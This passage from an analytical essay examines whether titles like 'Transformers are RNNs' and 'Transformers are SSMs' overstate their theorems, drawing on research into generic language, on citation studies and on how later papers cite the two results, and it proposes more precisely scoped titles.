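Finally, two exactly equal formulas agree on a text of any length, but an approximation is only known to work at the lengths on which someone has tested it. A fixed-state student that retrieves every fact from 32,000 tokens may still fail at a million, and the memory bounds guarantee that it will fail at some length.

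## The case that such titles are harmless shorthand

The arguments so far treat "Transformers are RNNs" as a literal claim about causal transformers in general. Another defence is that specialists read the title as a pointer to a connection between two kinds of model, and look to the subtitle, abstract and text to see which versions the connection covers. This defence works only if specialists do read the title as a restricted claim and the paper states the restriction where they will see it.

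### Generic titles as messages to specialists

Titles that make unquantified claims are common in science. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, argues that they are messages to other experts. On this account, "Ks are F" means that F is one of the properties that make K a useful category for research in the field. How many Ks must have the property depends on the field. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass", a title from theoretical physics, is about all sound waves. "Americans overestimate social class mobility", a title from social psychology, means that the average American estimate is too high, which could be true even if most Americans got it right. Experts can tell the difference because they know what kind of evidence each field works with.

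Lemeire also thinks leaving the conditions out can be useful, because researchers can then agree on a broad fact before they know exactly when it holds. This argument fits the 2020 paper fairly well, since Katharopoulos and colleagues called their recurrent form "a first step" towards understanding how transformers relate to recurrent networks. It fits the 2024 paper less well, because Dao and Gu knew the conditions for their duality and stated them precisely.

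A bigger difficulty is that if experts interpret a title by the standards of the field, a title that announces a mathematical result should have no exceptions, like the one about sound waves. Dao and Gu use "are" in this strict sense in a section heading of the same paper, "State Space Models are Semiseparable Matrices". The heading is true of every SSM, and the converse is also true. A reader can't tell from the wording that "are" is strict in the heading but loose in the title.

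A defender could reply that specialists don't rely on the wording. By 2024 they had good reason to doubt that softmax attention could be an SSM with a fixed state, so they would have looked for a narrower meaning. Readers in 2020 had less basis for doing so. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that the literature treated transformers as fundamentally different from recurrent networks. Their title therefore made a new claim, and readers couldn't know in advance how broadly it applied.

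### Dao and Gu's footnote

The best evidence that a title of this kind was meant as shorthand is the footnote mentioned earlier, from Dao and Gu's introduction. It begins "Technically speaking" and limits their connections to "certain flavors of attention". When they explain the homage, they credit the 2020 paper, "which first showed that 'Transformers are RNNs'".

That is the wording of the preprint. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Dao and Gu changed "which" to "who" to credit the researchers instead of the paper. The meaning is otherwise the same, and so are the title and abstract. A few lines later, they made a more significant change by removing from their list of contributions the overly broad claim, discussed earlier, that any kernel attention with a fast recurrent form must be an SSM.

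In the footnote, Dao and Gu explain what they meant by their own title, but they are less careful with the older one. They repeat "Transformers are RNNs" as something the 2020 paper "showed", with no qualification except the quotation marks. In the main text of the same paragraph, they describe the same theorem more precisely, as a connection between "autoregressive attention and linear RNNs" that rests on an equivalence between kernelised attention and "a particular linear recurrence".

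This supports the shorthand defence, because two experts used the slogan while plainly knowing its limits. But the slogan could mislead a reader who looked only at the footnote into concluding that the 2024 title is loose and the 2020 title is exact.

"Certain flavors" also understates the restriction, because the duality doesn't cover softmax self-attention, which Dao and Gu later call "by far the most common and important variant" of attention. The footnote omits the restriction on the SSM, which must have a single decay rate for its whole state.

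### Where each paper states its scope

Both papers disclose their limits, but not in the same places.

| Part of the paper | *Transformers are RNNs* | *Transformers are SSMs* |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | Includes "autoregressive" and "linear attention" | Names structured state space duality, but not linear attention or causal masking |
| Abstract | Describes attention built from feature maps and its "relationship" to RNNs | Describes connections between SSMs and "variants of attention" |
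| Introduction | Derives the link to RNNs from the linear formulation | Has the footnote, and describes a "large intersection" between the two families |
| Technical sections | Call an exact linear form of softmax "infeasible", but extend the recurrence to softmax "in theory" | List the missing softmax as a difference from standard attention, and restrict the SSM to one decay rate |

Someone who sees only the words before the colon misses all of this. A reader of the full 2020 title at least learns that linear attention is involved. The only clue in the full 2024 title is the name of a duality that the paper itself introduces, so a newcomer couldn't work out the scope from it.

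Both abstracts make weaker claims than the titles. The 2024 abstract describes the two families as "quite closely related", not identical. But it doesn't mention softmax or linear attention, so a reader who stops there learns that the paper covers some variants of attention, but doesn't learn that it leaves out the usual one. The ICML version doesn't state plainly that "the softmax is dropped" until the third page. The preprint later summarises the main result as showing that "a particular case" of structured SSMs coincides with "a particular case" of structured attention. That sentence describes the scope accurately, but few people who know the title will have read that far.

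The shorthand defence is weaker for the 2020 paper because its text doesn't consistently narrow the title. Katharopoulos and colleagues repeat "Transformers are RNNs" as the heading of the section that presents the recurrence. In the conclusion, they write that they "express the transformer model as a recurrent neural network" and that this makes inference thousands of times faster. The first claim applies to softmax transformers only under the broad definition of an RNN, and the speed-up requires linear attention. A reader could easily think that one result both covers softmax transformers and provides the speed-up.

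So the defence describes Dao and Gu's intentions well, but not those of Katharopoulos and colleagues.

### How readers interpret generic claims

Whether the shorthand is harmless also depends on how readers interpret it. Most of the evidence on this comes from psychology and medicine, so it can only suggest how readers might interpret titles about transformers.

DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, examined 1,149 psychology articles and found at least one generic statement in the titles, highlights or abstracts of 89% of them. Callanan told UC Santa Cruz (2019) that an article can report what the five-year-olds in a study did or, generically, what five-year-olds do. In the team's experiments, even changing "were" to "are" influenced how important readers thought a finding was, according to TheScienceBreaker's *how scientists communicate*.

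If such titles are harmless shorthand, experts should read claims like these more narrowly than other people do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from those two fields, some generic ("statins reduce..."), some in the past tense, and some with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Two AI models also answered the same questions, 50 times each.

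| Group | Rating of generic claims compared with laypeople |
|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.32 points narrower |
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 points narrower |
| Other scientists | 0.23 points narrower (not statistically significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 points broader |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 points broader |

The prediction held for experts in the relevant fields, although the differences were modest. Peters and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the field matters more than general scientific training. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because there were only about 20 "other scientists" and their ratings leaned the same way as the specialists'. If the pattern carries over to machine learning, researchers who work on attention would read "Transformers are SSMs" more cautiously than students or journalists.

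The comparison with generic claims about statins is inexact. Such a claim leaves open how far a finding extends beyond the patients in a study, which further data could help show. "Transformers are SSMs" omits a condition of a theorem, and further data would not make the theorem apply to softmax attention.

When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a finding, 64% of human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic version. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic version 52% of the time. Past-tense conclusions also scored slightly higher for credibility than generic ones, by 0.05 points, so a narrower claim doesn't necessarily seem weaker.

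Generic titles are also risky as shorthand because a writer can defend one by pointing to a few cases, even though readers take it to cover nearly every case. Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that people accept generics as true on very little evidence. But Peters and colleagues cite earlier work in which undergraduates took generics to refer to almost all members of a kind.

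### When the qualifier is missing from the title

Research on Alzheimer's disease in mice offers a closer parallel, since the missing words are a scope qualifier. *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* compared mouse studies that mentioned mice in their titles with those that didn't. Mice or a similar qualifier appeared in 46.2% of the 862 news headlines about papers with mice in their titles, but in only 10.4% of the 673 headlines about the other papers. The papers without mice in their titles also received more coverage, averaging 3.9 news stories each compared with 3.0.

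This large difference suggests that people who pass on a result often take its scope from the title, even when the paper states it elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the titles caused the headlines, because scientists who leave mice out of a title may also leave them out of the press release. Even when the title named mice, more than half of the headlines left them out.

AI summaries can lose qualifiers too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. Three of them (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. If 20% of human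 summaries contained one, for instance, that ratio would imply that about 55% of the models' summaries did.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result weakens the defence that the abstract and text explain the title's scope, because someone who reads only a summary may never see the word "linear", even if the paper states it clearly.

### Short titles and citations

A short, bold title might still be worth some loss of precision if it helps a paper attract readers. Citation studies provide limited support for this.

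Letchford, Moat and Preis (2015), in *The advantage of short paper titles*, collected the 20,000 most cited papers from each year between 2007 and 2013. For 2010, the correlation between title length and citations was −0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that the shorter-titled of two randomly chosen papers would have more citations about 53.5% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the journal, the correlation shrank to −0.02, which lowers that figure to about 51%. With the same adjustment, they found no significant relationship for 2011 to 2013.

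The relationship was stronger between journals, at −0.19 for 2010, so journals with shorter titles tended to have more citations per paper. Letchford and colleagues suggest that short titles may be easier to understand, but also point out that prestigious journals may limit title length and that minor results may get longer titles.

These findings don't clearly apply to the transformer papers. Letchford and colleagues counted every character in a title, including spaces and punctuation. The part before the colon is short in both transformer titles, but the full 2020 title has 77 characters and the full 2024 title has 105.

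Titles that state a result may attract more citations. Paiva, Lima and Paiva (2012), in *Articles with short titles describing the results are cited more often*, studied 423 articles published in October 2008 by open-access biomedical and scientific journals. By December 2011, articles whose titles described results had more citations than those whose titles described methods, even after adjustment for other features of the title. Titles with a colon or hyphen had fewer citations, but that difference disappeared after adjustment. Njire Braticevic, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *Title does matter*, studied 30 medical laboratory journals and also found more citations for titles that stated a finding.

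Many medical journals prohibit declarative titles and a few require them, according to *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (Wager, Altman and colleagues, 2016).

None of these correlations shows that a title caused the extra citations, because important results may be easier to state in a few words. They also can't show whether anyone misread a title, because a citation counts the same whether or not the person citing the paper understood its scope. Evidence of misreading has to come from what later papers write about the result.

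## How later papers state the two results

A writer who cites *Transformers are RNNs* or *Transformers are SSMs* usually has to reduce a theorem to one sentence, and can easily lose the qualifiers that limit its scope. Citations are therefore a useful test of the shorthand defence, because the people who cite these papers are mostly the specialists the defence applies to. If they keep the qualifiers, the titles probably do little harm among experts.

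### Four kinds of citing sentence

Citing sentences fall into four kinds. The examples in this table are invented and refer to the 2024 result.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope kept | "SSMs with a single decay rate are equivalent to linear attention with a decay mask." |
| Scope dropped on one side | "SSMs are equivalent to linear attention." |
| Scope dropped on both sides | "SSMs are equivalent to attention." |
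| A different claim | "Dao and Gu made Mamba faster." |

The last kind isn't necessarily a mistake, since both papers contain more than one result. A writer who has just defined attention without a softmax has also limited the claim to that kind of attention, even if the next sentence says only "attention".

The 2020 result is easier to cite correctly because it needs fewer qualifiers. Every causal linear attention layer is an RNN, so a writer only has to qualify "transformers". The 2024 result is an equivalence between parts of two families, so a writer has to qualify both terms.

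### Citations of the 2020 result

Wen and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with showing that "Linear Transformers (Transformers with linear attention) can be expressed as RNNs". They don't mention the causal mask here, but their formal definition of a transformer includes one. Without the word "linear", their background section would contradict their main result, which separates RNNs, including linear transformers, from transformers with softmax attention.

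Other papers also limit the 2020 result to linear attention. Rochau describes the contribution as "the recurrent evaluation of linear attention". *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient language models, replaces the exponential in the softmax formula with a product of feature maps before giving the recurrent form. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal*, by Aditya Singh, also replaces the softmax first, then gives one formula for attention over a whole sequence and another, with running sums, for causal attention.

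Both surveys are less precise about how linear attention relates to softmax. Sun and colleagues list elu(x) + 1 among the feature maps that approximate the exponential score, and Singh writes that its positive values approximate the behaviour of softmax. But elu(x) + 1 guarantees only that the scores are positive, and it spreads attention much more evenly than softmax does.

Some writers cite the 2020 paper for something else. Fichtl and colleagues cite it for making attention run in linear time, under a heading about non-recurrent attention variants. They explain that they sort architectures by main design motivation, so this isn't an error, but a reader who took the title literally wouldn't look for the paper there. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh cites it for the point that a finite number of features generally can't reproduce softmax exactly. This is accurate, and is the main reason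 not to read the title literally.

Later papers don't always credit "Transformers are RNNs" for the equivalence. Singh writes that RetNet, a 2023 model, introduced the combination of parallel and recurrent forms for linear attention, although Katharopoulos and colleagues had derived both in 2020. Fichtl and colleagues describe RWKV-4, another 2023 model, as effectively turning linear attention into an RNN, and don't mention the earlier derivation at that point.

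### Citations of the 2024 result

Later papers more often omit the limits on the 2024 result. In their survey of SSMs, *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that "the equivalence between SSM and linear attention has already been established", citing Dao and Gu. They keep the word "linear" but don't restrict which SSMs the claim covers. An earlier section of the survey also omits this restriction. It derives the table of weights $M$ for transition matrices in general and doesn't mention the case of a single decay rate.

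How wrong the statement is depends on which SSMs it refers to. Hu and colleagues extended the duality to SSMs with diagonal transitions, so the statement holds in exact arithmetic for the recurrence in the original Mamba, but it fails for SSMs in general. In any case, Dao and Gu did not establish the wider version attributed to them.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the links between language models and control theory, the engineering field that SSMs come from. It states that Dao and Gu's duality shows that "both Transformer attention and LTV SSMs" are semiseparable matrix transformations. LTV (linear time-varying) SSMs are those whose matrices change from step to step. The statement is correct for these SSMs but not for softmax attention, whose blocks can have any rank once the text is long enough. The statement can't be read as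 referring only to attention without a softmax, because the review has already defined transformer attention with one.

In the same sentence, Nosrati and colleagues then write that selective SSMs, the kind used in Mamba, are equivalent to structured linear attention with a semiseparable mask. Here the attention side is right, but the SSM side is too broad, because the original Mamba has many decay rates and the 2024 duality allows only one. The reference at the end has the number they use elsewhere for the original Mamba paper, so a reader who checked it would probably not find the duality.

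*Not All Attention Is Equal* contains all four kinds of citation. Singh introduces SSMs as an alternative that doesn't use attention weights directly, then adds in brackets that the duality "shows the two are dual". This omits that the result covers only certain SSMs and certain forms of attention. A few paragraphs later, he writes that selective SSMs can be expressed as structured linear attention, which omits only the restriction on SSMs. A summary at the end of the theory section is accurate, describing a connection between "certain structured state-space models and attention-like matrix operations".

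In the remaining passage, Singh credits Dao and Gu with a different idea. After explaining how an SSM can be understood as linear attention, Singh writes that, conversely, attention can be viewed as an SSM whose state grows with the sequence, since it retains all the earlier keys and values. The word "conversely" makes this look like the other half of the duality, which is actually that linear attention with a mask of decay products is an SSM with a fixed-size state.

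The growing-state claim is also much weaker than the duality, because the triviality objection applies to it. In matrix terms, no block in the table of weights for a text of $T$ tokens can have a rank above $T$, so an SSM with $T$ numbers in its state could reproduce any causal table.

Other writers describe the same growing state without attributing it to the duality. Sun and colleagues list softmax attention in a table of memory update rules, where its rule is to append each new key and value to the state. Nosrati and colleagues, in a separate part of their review, treat a language model as a control system whose state is the whole sequence of tokens so far.

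Fichtl and colleagues' statement that Mamba-2 "unifies structured SSMs with attention mechanisms" is harder to classify, because "unifies" could mean something weaker than "is equivalent to". If it does mean equivalence, the sentence leaves out the limits on which SSMs and which attention mechanisms are equivalent. Their category of structured SSMs includes S4, an older design that the 2024 duality doesn't cover, and they don't say which attention mechanisms they mean. They do mention that the new layer is slightly less expressive, but not in what way.

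*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026), a paper on compressing neural networks, states the limits most explicitly. Kalvakolanu writes that Dao and Gu restrict the transition matrix to $A = aI$ and obtain a map identical to masked linear attention. In a later section, Kalvakolanu calls the duality "exact but narrow" because it holds only in this case.

Even this account has two technical slips. One is that Kalvakolanu gives the weight of input $s$ in output $t$ as $C_t a^{t-s} B_s$, which makes the decay the same at every step. In the duality, the decay can change with each token, as in the earlier example with decays of 0.5 and 0.8, so this version is narrower than the theorem.

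Kalvakolanu also calls the whole table of weights 1-semiseparable, which is guaranteed only if the state holds a single number. In the same example, the state held two numbers, and the second and third rows of the table began

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0.4&3.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second entry is three times the first in the top row and eight times the first in the bottom row. The block therefore has rank two, and only the mask is 1-semiseparable.

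The abstract of the same paper is less precise than the body. There, Kalvakolanu refers to a duality "between linear attention and structured state-space models" and leaves out the restriction on the SSM, probably because the abstract had to mention the duality in passing, as the last item in a long list.

A later work can also repeat the title and keep the scope. Graphcore Research, the research group of a chip company, published a short online summary of Dao and Gu's paper under the paper's own title. One of its first sentences limits the equivalence to "specific conditions", and it later explains that the transition matrix must have the form $aI$ and that the mask must have a matching structure. Rochau is equally careful. He gives the relevant section numbers in Dao and Gu's paper and cites the extension to diagonal SSMs separately, so readers can tell which paper proved what.

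### The tally

Of the statements about the two papers in these nine sources, 20 are worth classifying. A sentence with two claims, such as one in the control-theory review, counts as two statements.

| Kind | 2020 result | 2024 result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope kept | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Dropped on one side | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Dropped on both sides | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A different claim | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Three of the five different claims are accurate. Two are mentioned above, and in the third, Sun and colleagues cite Dao and Gu for simplifying the state matrix to a scalar, without discussing the equivalence. The other two are the growing-state claim and a questionable claim by Sun and colleagues about who invented linear attention, discussed below.

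This sample is hand-picked, so its percentages don't estimate how often writers lose the scope. Six of the 20 statements come from *Not All Attention Is Equal*. Five of the nine sources are surveys or reviews, three are research papers and one is an online summary, so the sample doesn't cover encyclopedia articles, lecture notes or news stories. Every sampled statement of the 2020 result keeps the scope, but the sample leaves out Dao and Gu's own footnote, which repeated the 2020 title without a qualifier.

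What the sample does establish is that both outcomes occur among specialists, sometimes within a single document.

### Citation errors in other fields

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. The sources did not support 16.9% of the claims, and about half of these errors were major. Accuracy had not improved over time. A 2015 meta-analysis by the same two researchers had put the error rate at about 25%.

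Errors can also accumulate as papers cite one another. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg traced a claim about a protein's role in a muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. Papers that supported the claim received most of the citations, while papers with contrary evidence received few. Some writers also cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. The study shows how a qualifier can disappear permanently. Once enough papers have dropped it, later writers can copy the unqualified version from one another without checking the original. Greenberg was studying how a belief spreads, so these figures are not an error rate.

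By a strict standard, nine of the 20 statements in the sample would probably count as errors: the seven that drop a qualifier and two of the different claims. This doesn't show that machine learning is worse than medicine, where the figure is 17%, because the medical studies checked large sets of citations, whereas this sample favours passages that discuss the two results in enough detail to classify. The medical figures are still a useful baseline, because citation errors are common even when a paper's title makes no bold claim. Finding some errors about the transformer papers therefore doesn't show that their titles are at fault.

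### Whether the titles cause the loss

In this sample, writers dropped the scope of the 2024 result but not the 2020 result. Both titles leave the scope out of the words before the colon, so the titles are probably not the main cause of the omission. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2020 result has a convenient name. A writer who says "linear attention" or "linear transformer" includes the qualifier without trying, but an SSM with a single decay rate has no equally familiar name.

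The qualifiers that writers drop also suggest that the title isn't the source of their errors. Of the seven statements that make the 2024 result too broad, six overstate which SSMs it covers and only three overstate which kinds of attention it covers (two do both). Yet "Transformers are SSMs" is misleading mainly about attention. On the inclusion reading, the title can be true of the right transformers without restricting "SSMs". Writers most often make the opposite error, treating too many SSMs as forms of attention.

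Dao and Gu's footnote wouldn't have prevented this error, because it qualifies only the attention side of the equivalence. The limit to a single decay rate appears only in the technical sections, and that placement probably matters more than the title.

Writers also seem to keep a result's original scope when their own argument depends on it. Wen and colleagues needed to distinguish linear from softmax attention, and Rochau was classifying SSMs by their transitions. Survey writers often have only a sentence for each paper, and less depends on its precision. With so few sources, this pattern is only plausible.

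Shen, Zhang and colleagues posted *Efficient Attention: Attention with Linear Complexities* in 2018, about a year and a half before the "RNNs" paper. Its title is plain, but its method is similar in that it also multiplies the keys by the values first. In the main version, one softmax normalises each query across its features, and another normalises each feature of the keys across all positions in the input. The second softmax suits images, which the model receives all at once, but it doesn't directly give a recurrence for text, because normalising an early key requires the later ones.

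Fichtl and colleagues cite both papers in one sentence for a linear-time reformulation of attention, so the plain title and the bold title made no difference there. (They appear to list Shen under his given name, Zhuoran.) Sun and colleagues, however, overlook the earlier paper and write that the 2020 paper "initially proposed" linear attention. A memorable title may have helped the 2020 paper get the credit, but its content could explain this equally well. It also covered causal attention and text generation, which matter more to a survey of language models than the earlier paper's work on object detection.

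A more basic problem with the comparison is that Shen and colleagues didn't claim that attention is recurrent, so nobody can exaggerate that claim when citing them. They did make a broad claim in their abstract, which describes the method as "equivalent to dot-product attention", although this is exact only for a version without softmax. The word "equivalent" isn't in the title, so anyone who repeats it must have taken it from the abstract or the text. A plain title therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper's scope is clear, and a fair comparison would have to consider the abstract too.

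An experiment could separate the two. It would use four versions of a short paper about a little-known result, each pairing a bold or qualified title with a bold or qualified abstract. Machine learning researchers would each read one version, write a sentence citing it as if for a related-work section, and then answer questions about what the result covers, such as whether it applies to ordinary softmax attention. People who hadn't seen the titles would sort the sentences into the four kinds.

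About 300 participants, 75 for each version, would be enough to detect a large effect. For example, if 40% of people dropped a qualifier after reading a bold title and 25% did so after reading a qualified one, a study of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Existing papers could provide weaker evidence with less work. Feng and colleagues' paper has circulated as both *Attention as an RNN* and *Viewing Attention as a Recurrent Neural Network*, so one could compare the sentences that cite each version. But its abstract changed along with the title, and only the experiment could show which change mattered.

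## The case for titles that state their scope

Many people see a paper's title in a reference list or search results, with little else to tell them what the paper covers, and never open the paper. The main argument for stating the scope in the title is that the title should be true on its own. This argument doesn't depend on bold titles causing citation errors, because researchers who cite a paper can check the text.

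In *What’s not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, 440 of the 1,535 news headlines copied a paper's title word for word, almost all on one website that lists new Alzheimer's research. These copies account for much of the gap described earlier, in which headlines mentioned mice far more often when the title did. Among the other headlines, 19.9% mentioned mice when the title did and 13.6% when it didn't. A qualifier therefore helps most where people copy the title in full, as they do in reference lists.

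No title can list every condition of a theorem. A reasonable standard is that someone who knows the terms but reads only the title shouldn't come to believe anything false. In a title of the form "X are Y", the words that prevent this can modify X, Y or the verb.

### A qualifier on the subject

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, limited the subject. A fast weight programmer is a design that Schmidhuber introduced in the early 1990s. In most networks, the weights stay the same after training. In this one, a "slow" network learns to change the weights of a "fast" network each time an input arrives. One way to do this is to add a table made from two vectors, now known as a key and a value:

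$$W_i = W_{i-1} + v_i\,k_i^{\top}, \qquad y_i = W_i\,q_i$$

Removing the softmax from causal attention gives exactly this. $W$ is the transpose of the state $S$ from the 2020 derivation. Linear attention with a denominator also needs the running sum $Z$, so Schlag and colleagues claim equivalence "apart from normalisation".

"Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers" would be false without the word "Linear", because a softmax transformer stores each key and value separately instead of adding them into one table. The title still omits the causal mask and the denominator, but that is much less likely to mislead a specialist. "Secretly" doesn't limit the claim and suggests that nobody had noticed the connection, though Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a 2016 paper had already related fast weights to attention.

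They used the equivalence to derive a limit on memory. A table returns stored values without interference only if their keys are at right angles, and keys with $C$ numbers allow at most $C$ such directions. Suppose a table stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. If the table then adds the value 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 11.

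Schlag and colleagues used the delta rule, described earlier, to reduce the problem. The table already returns 8.6 for the third key, so the layer adds only the missing 1.4. The table then returns 10 for the third key, and 5.84 instead of 11 for the query (1, 0). In the full method, the layer also learns how much of the difference to write. Softmax attention doesn't have this limit, so "Linear" in the title also identifies the models that the paper's main practical finding concerns.

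### A qualifier on the predicate

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, by Oren and colleagues, leaves "Transformers" unqualified and qualifies "RNNs" instead. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers*, by Tang and Xie (2026), also qualifies the second term. A differentiable neural computer is a network, typically an RNN, with an external memory that it learns to search, write to and erase. Tang and Xie define a reduced version that has no recurrent state in the network itself and can't erase or overwrite its memory. It adds one value vector to the memory for each token and searches the memory by content. They state that a causal transformer layer is "exactly" this reduced version.

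"Stateless" here refers only to the network that controls the memory. After 1,000 tokens, the memory holds 1,000 value vectors, which Oren and colleagues count as part of the state. One title therefore describes transformers as multi-state and the other as stateless, although both refer to much the same stored tokens. A newcomer who saw both in a reference list would reasonably think they disagreed.

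The proof by Tang and Xie also has a gap. Ordinary attention compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens so far. The machine in the proof instead compares the token's key with the stored values, and never uses the query matrix that appears in the theorem. Suppose two texts end with the same token, and their earlier tokens have the same values but different keys. The machine's memory contains only values, so its output is the same for both texts, but ordinary attention can give different outputs. Storing the keys as well and having the network produce a query would fix this.

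Even with that repair, most readers would learn very little from the qualifier. Tang and Xie defined the "stateless" machine by removing the features that transformers lack, so a transformer naturally fits the definition. "Multi-state" is also a term that its paper introduced. Specialists can tell from these words that the titles aren't about ordinary RNNs or neural computers, but even they have to read the papers to learn what the titles mean.

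### A qualifier on the verb

The title *Viewing Attention as a Recurrent Neural Network* uses "viewing ... as" instead of "is". The preprint by Feng and colleagues had only "as". Oren and colleagues used softer wording in their abstract, writing that transformers "can in fact be conceptualized as" multi-state RNNs, but kept "are" in the title.

A softer verb makes a title safer because it suggests a resemblance, and a claim of resemblance can hardly be false. However, it doesn't show readers where the result applies. "Viewing" doesn't indicate that every query needs its own recurrence, which is the main limit on this result. It may also lead readers to doubt the equality, which is certain for a single query.

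Participants in the study by Peters and colleagues disliked a similar vagueness in "might", and one complained that it "avoids stating anything at all". Hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower than generic ones for credibility on a five-point scale, and 0.07 points lower for impact. These small penalties are for expressing uncertainty. A word like "linear" may avoid them because it limits a claim without making it sound uncertain.

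*Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes* (Yang, 2026) also uses "as". According to the abstract, transformers carry out exact Bayesian inference when their internal updates satisfy "a Bayes joint-distribution condition". A reader could not infer that condition from "as" or "complete".

### "Transformers are Bayesian Networks"

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) has no qualifier in any of the three places. A Bayesian network represents a set of uncertain facts as points joined by arrows that can't form a loop. It gives the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that point to it. Belief propagation is an algorithm that works out probabilities on such a network by repeatedly updating each point's probability from those of its neighbours.

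The general theorem applies to a "sigmoid transformer", whose feed-forward network uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to map any number to a value between 0 and 1. For any weights, one forward pass equals one round of *weighted* belief propagation on a graph built from the transformer. The graph's points are the tokens, its connections are the attention weights, and the feed-forward weights determine how beliefs combine.

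The paper calls its proof definitional, since the graph is constructed to make the two computations the same. It argues that finding this match is informative because nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation. This is fair, but the triviality objection to growing-state RNNs applies here too. The attention weights also depend on the text, so one trained transformer corresponds to a different graph for each input.

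A worked example shows how weak "weighted" can be. Suppose two neighbours have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4. The feed-forward network combines them as

$$\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(0.8) + w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(0.4) + b\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. With $w_0 = w_1 = 1$ and $b = 0$, the result is 0.73, which is the correct probability if the two are independent pieces of evidence and the starting odds were even. With $w_0 = 0.5$, it is 0.57. The general theorem covers both cases, but only the first gives the right answer.

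Exact inference requires much more:

- The feed-forward weights must be 1, 1 and 0, as in the first case. The paper also proves the converse, that a sigmoid transformer can't give exact answers for all inputs on graphs of this kind with any other weights.
- Each attention head must read from exactly one neighbour. Softmax with finite scores always gives the other tokens a little weight, so it meets this condition only in the limit.
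- The input must describe the graph explicitly, with numbers for each point's type, position, neighbour and probabilities.
- The graph must be a tree, and the transformer must run enough times for information to cross it. On graphs with loops, belief propagation may give wrong answers or never settle.

The experiments don't extend the exact result to ordinary language models. A transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to compute probabilities on two-variable graphs with an average error of 0.00075. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this transformer, because it used the ReLU function instead of the sigmoid. Another test ran belief propagation directly, without a transformer, on 500 small graphs with loops. The average error was at most 0.0036 for each type of graph.

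The title omits the word "sigmoid", although the original transformer used ReLU. It also doesn't distinguish the general theorem from the exact one. Most importantly, "are" is the wrong verb. The theorems are about a transformer running an algorithm on a network, which doesn't make the transformer that network. The graph in the general theorem also doesn't have to be a Bayesian network. The paper uses attention without a causal mask, so two tokens can attend to each other, which creates a directed cycle that a Bayesian network can't contain.

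Other work on the same subject shows that a title can state a limit on its claim. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* reports evidence that transformers trained on simple artificial sequences carry out partial Bayesian inference, shaped by their architecture. Readers can tell from "Constrained" that this isn't full Bayesian inference, even if they don't know what constrains it.

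### Testing more accurate titles

The table lists possible replacements, with word counts in brackets. For originals with a subtitle, the count includes only the words before the colon.

| Original | Replacement | What a newcomer would probably understand |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers are RNNs (3) | Causal linear attention is an RNN with a matrix-valued state (10) | Some kind of attention is an RNN |
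| Transformers are RNNs (3) | Causal linear transformers are RNNs (5) | Certain transformers are RNNs |
| Transformers are SSMs (3) | SSMs with scalar decay are masked linear attention (8) | Almost nothing |
| Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers (6) | Causal attention reads from an append-only memory (7) | Transformers look things up in a memory that only grows |
| Transformers are Bayesian Networks (4) | Sigmoid transformers perform weighted belief propagation (6) | Certain transformers do some kind of calculation with beliefs |

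The ten-word title matches the 2020 theorem if the vector in the theorem's state is treated as an extra column of the matrix. An online course module, *M3 — Linear attention is fast weights*, introduces linear transformers in almost the same way, as "an RNN with a matrix memory". However, "matrix-valued" is a poor choice for a title because the growing state of a softmax transformer is also a matrix. "Fixed-size" would be more informative and easier to understand.

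"Causal linear transformers are RNNs" is better than either. It is true in the usual sense of "RNN", which already implies a state of fixed size. It also covers whole models, since a stack of recurrent layers is itself an RNN. It is only two words longer than the original. Its weakness is the word "causal", which a newcomer may take to mean that the model understands cause and effect.

The title about scalar decay also matches its theorem, if "linear attention" includes versions without a denominator. "Scalar" means only that the decay at each step is a single number, though some readers could take it to mean that the number is the same at every step.

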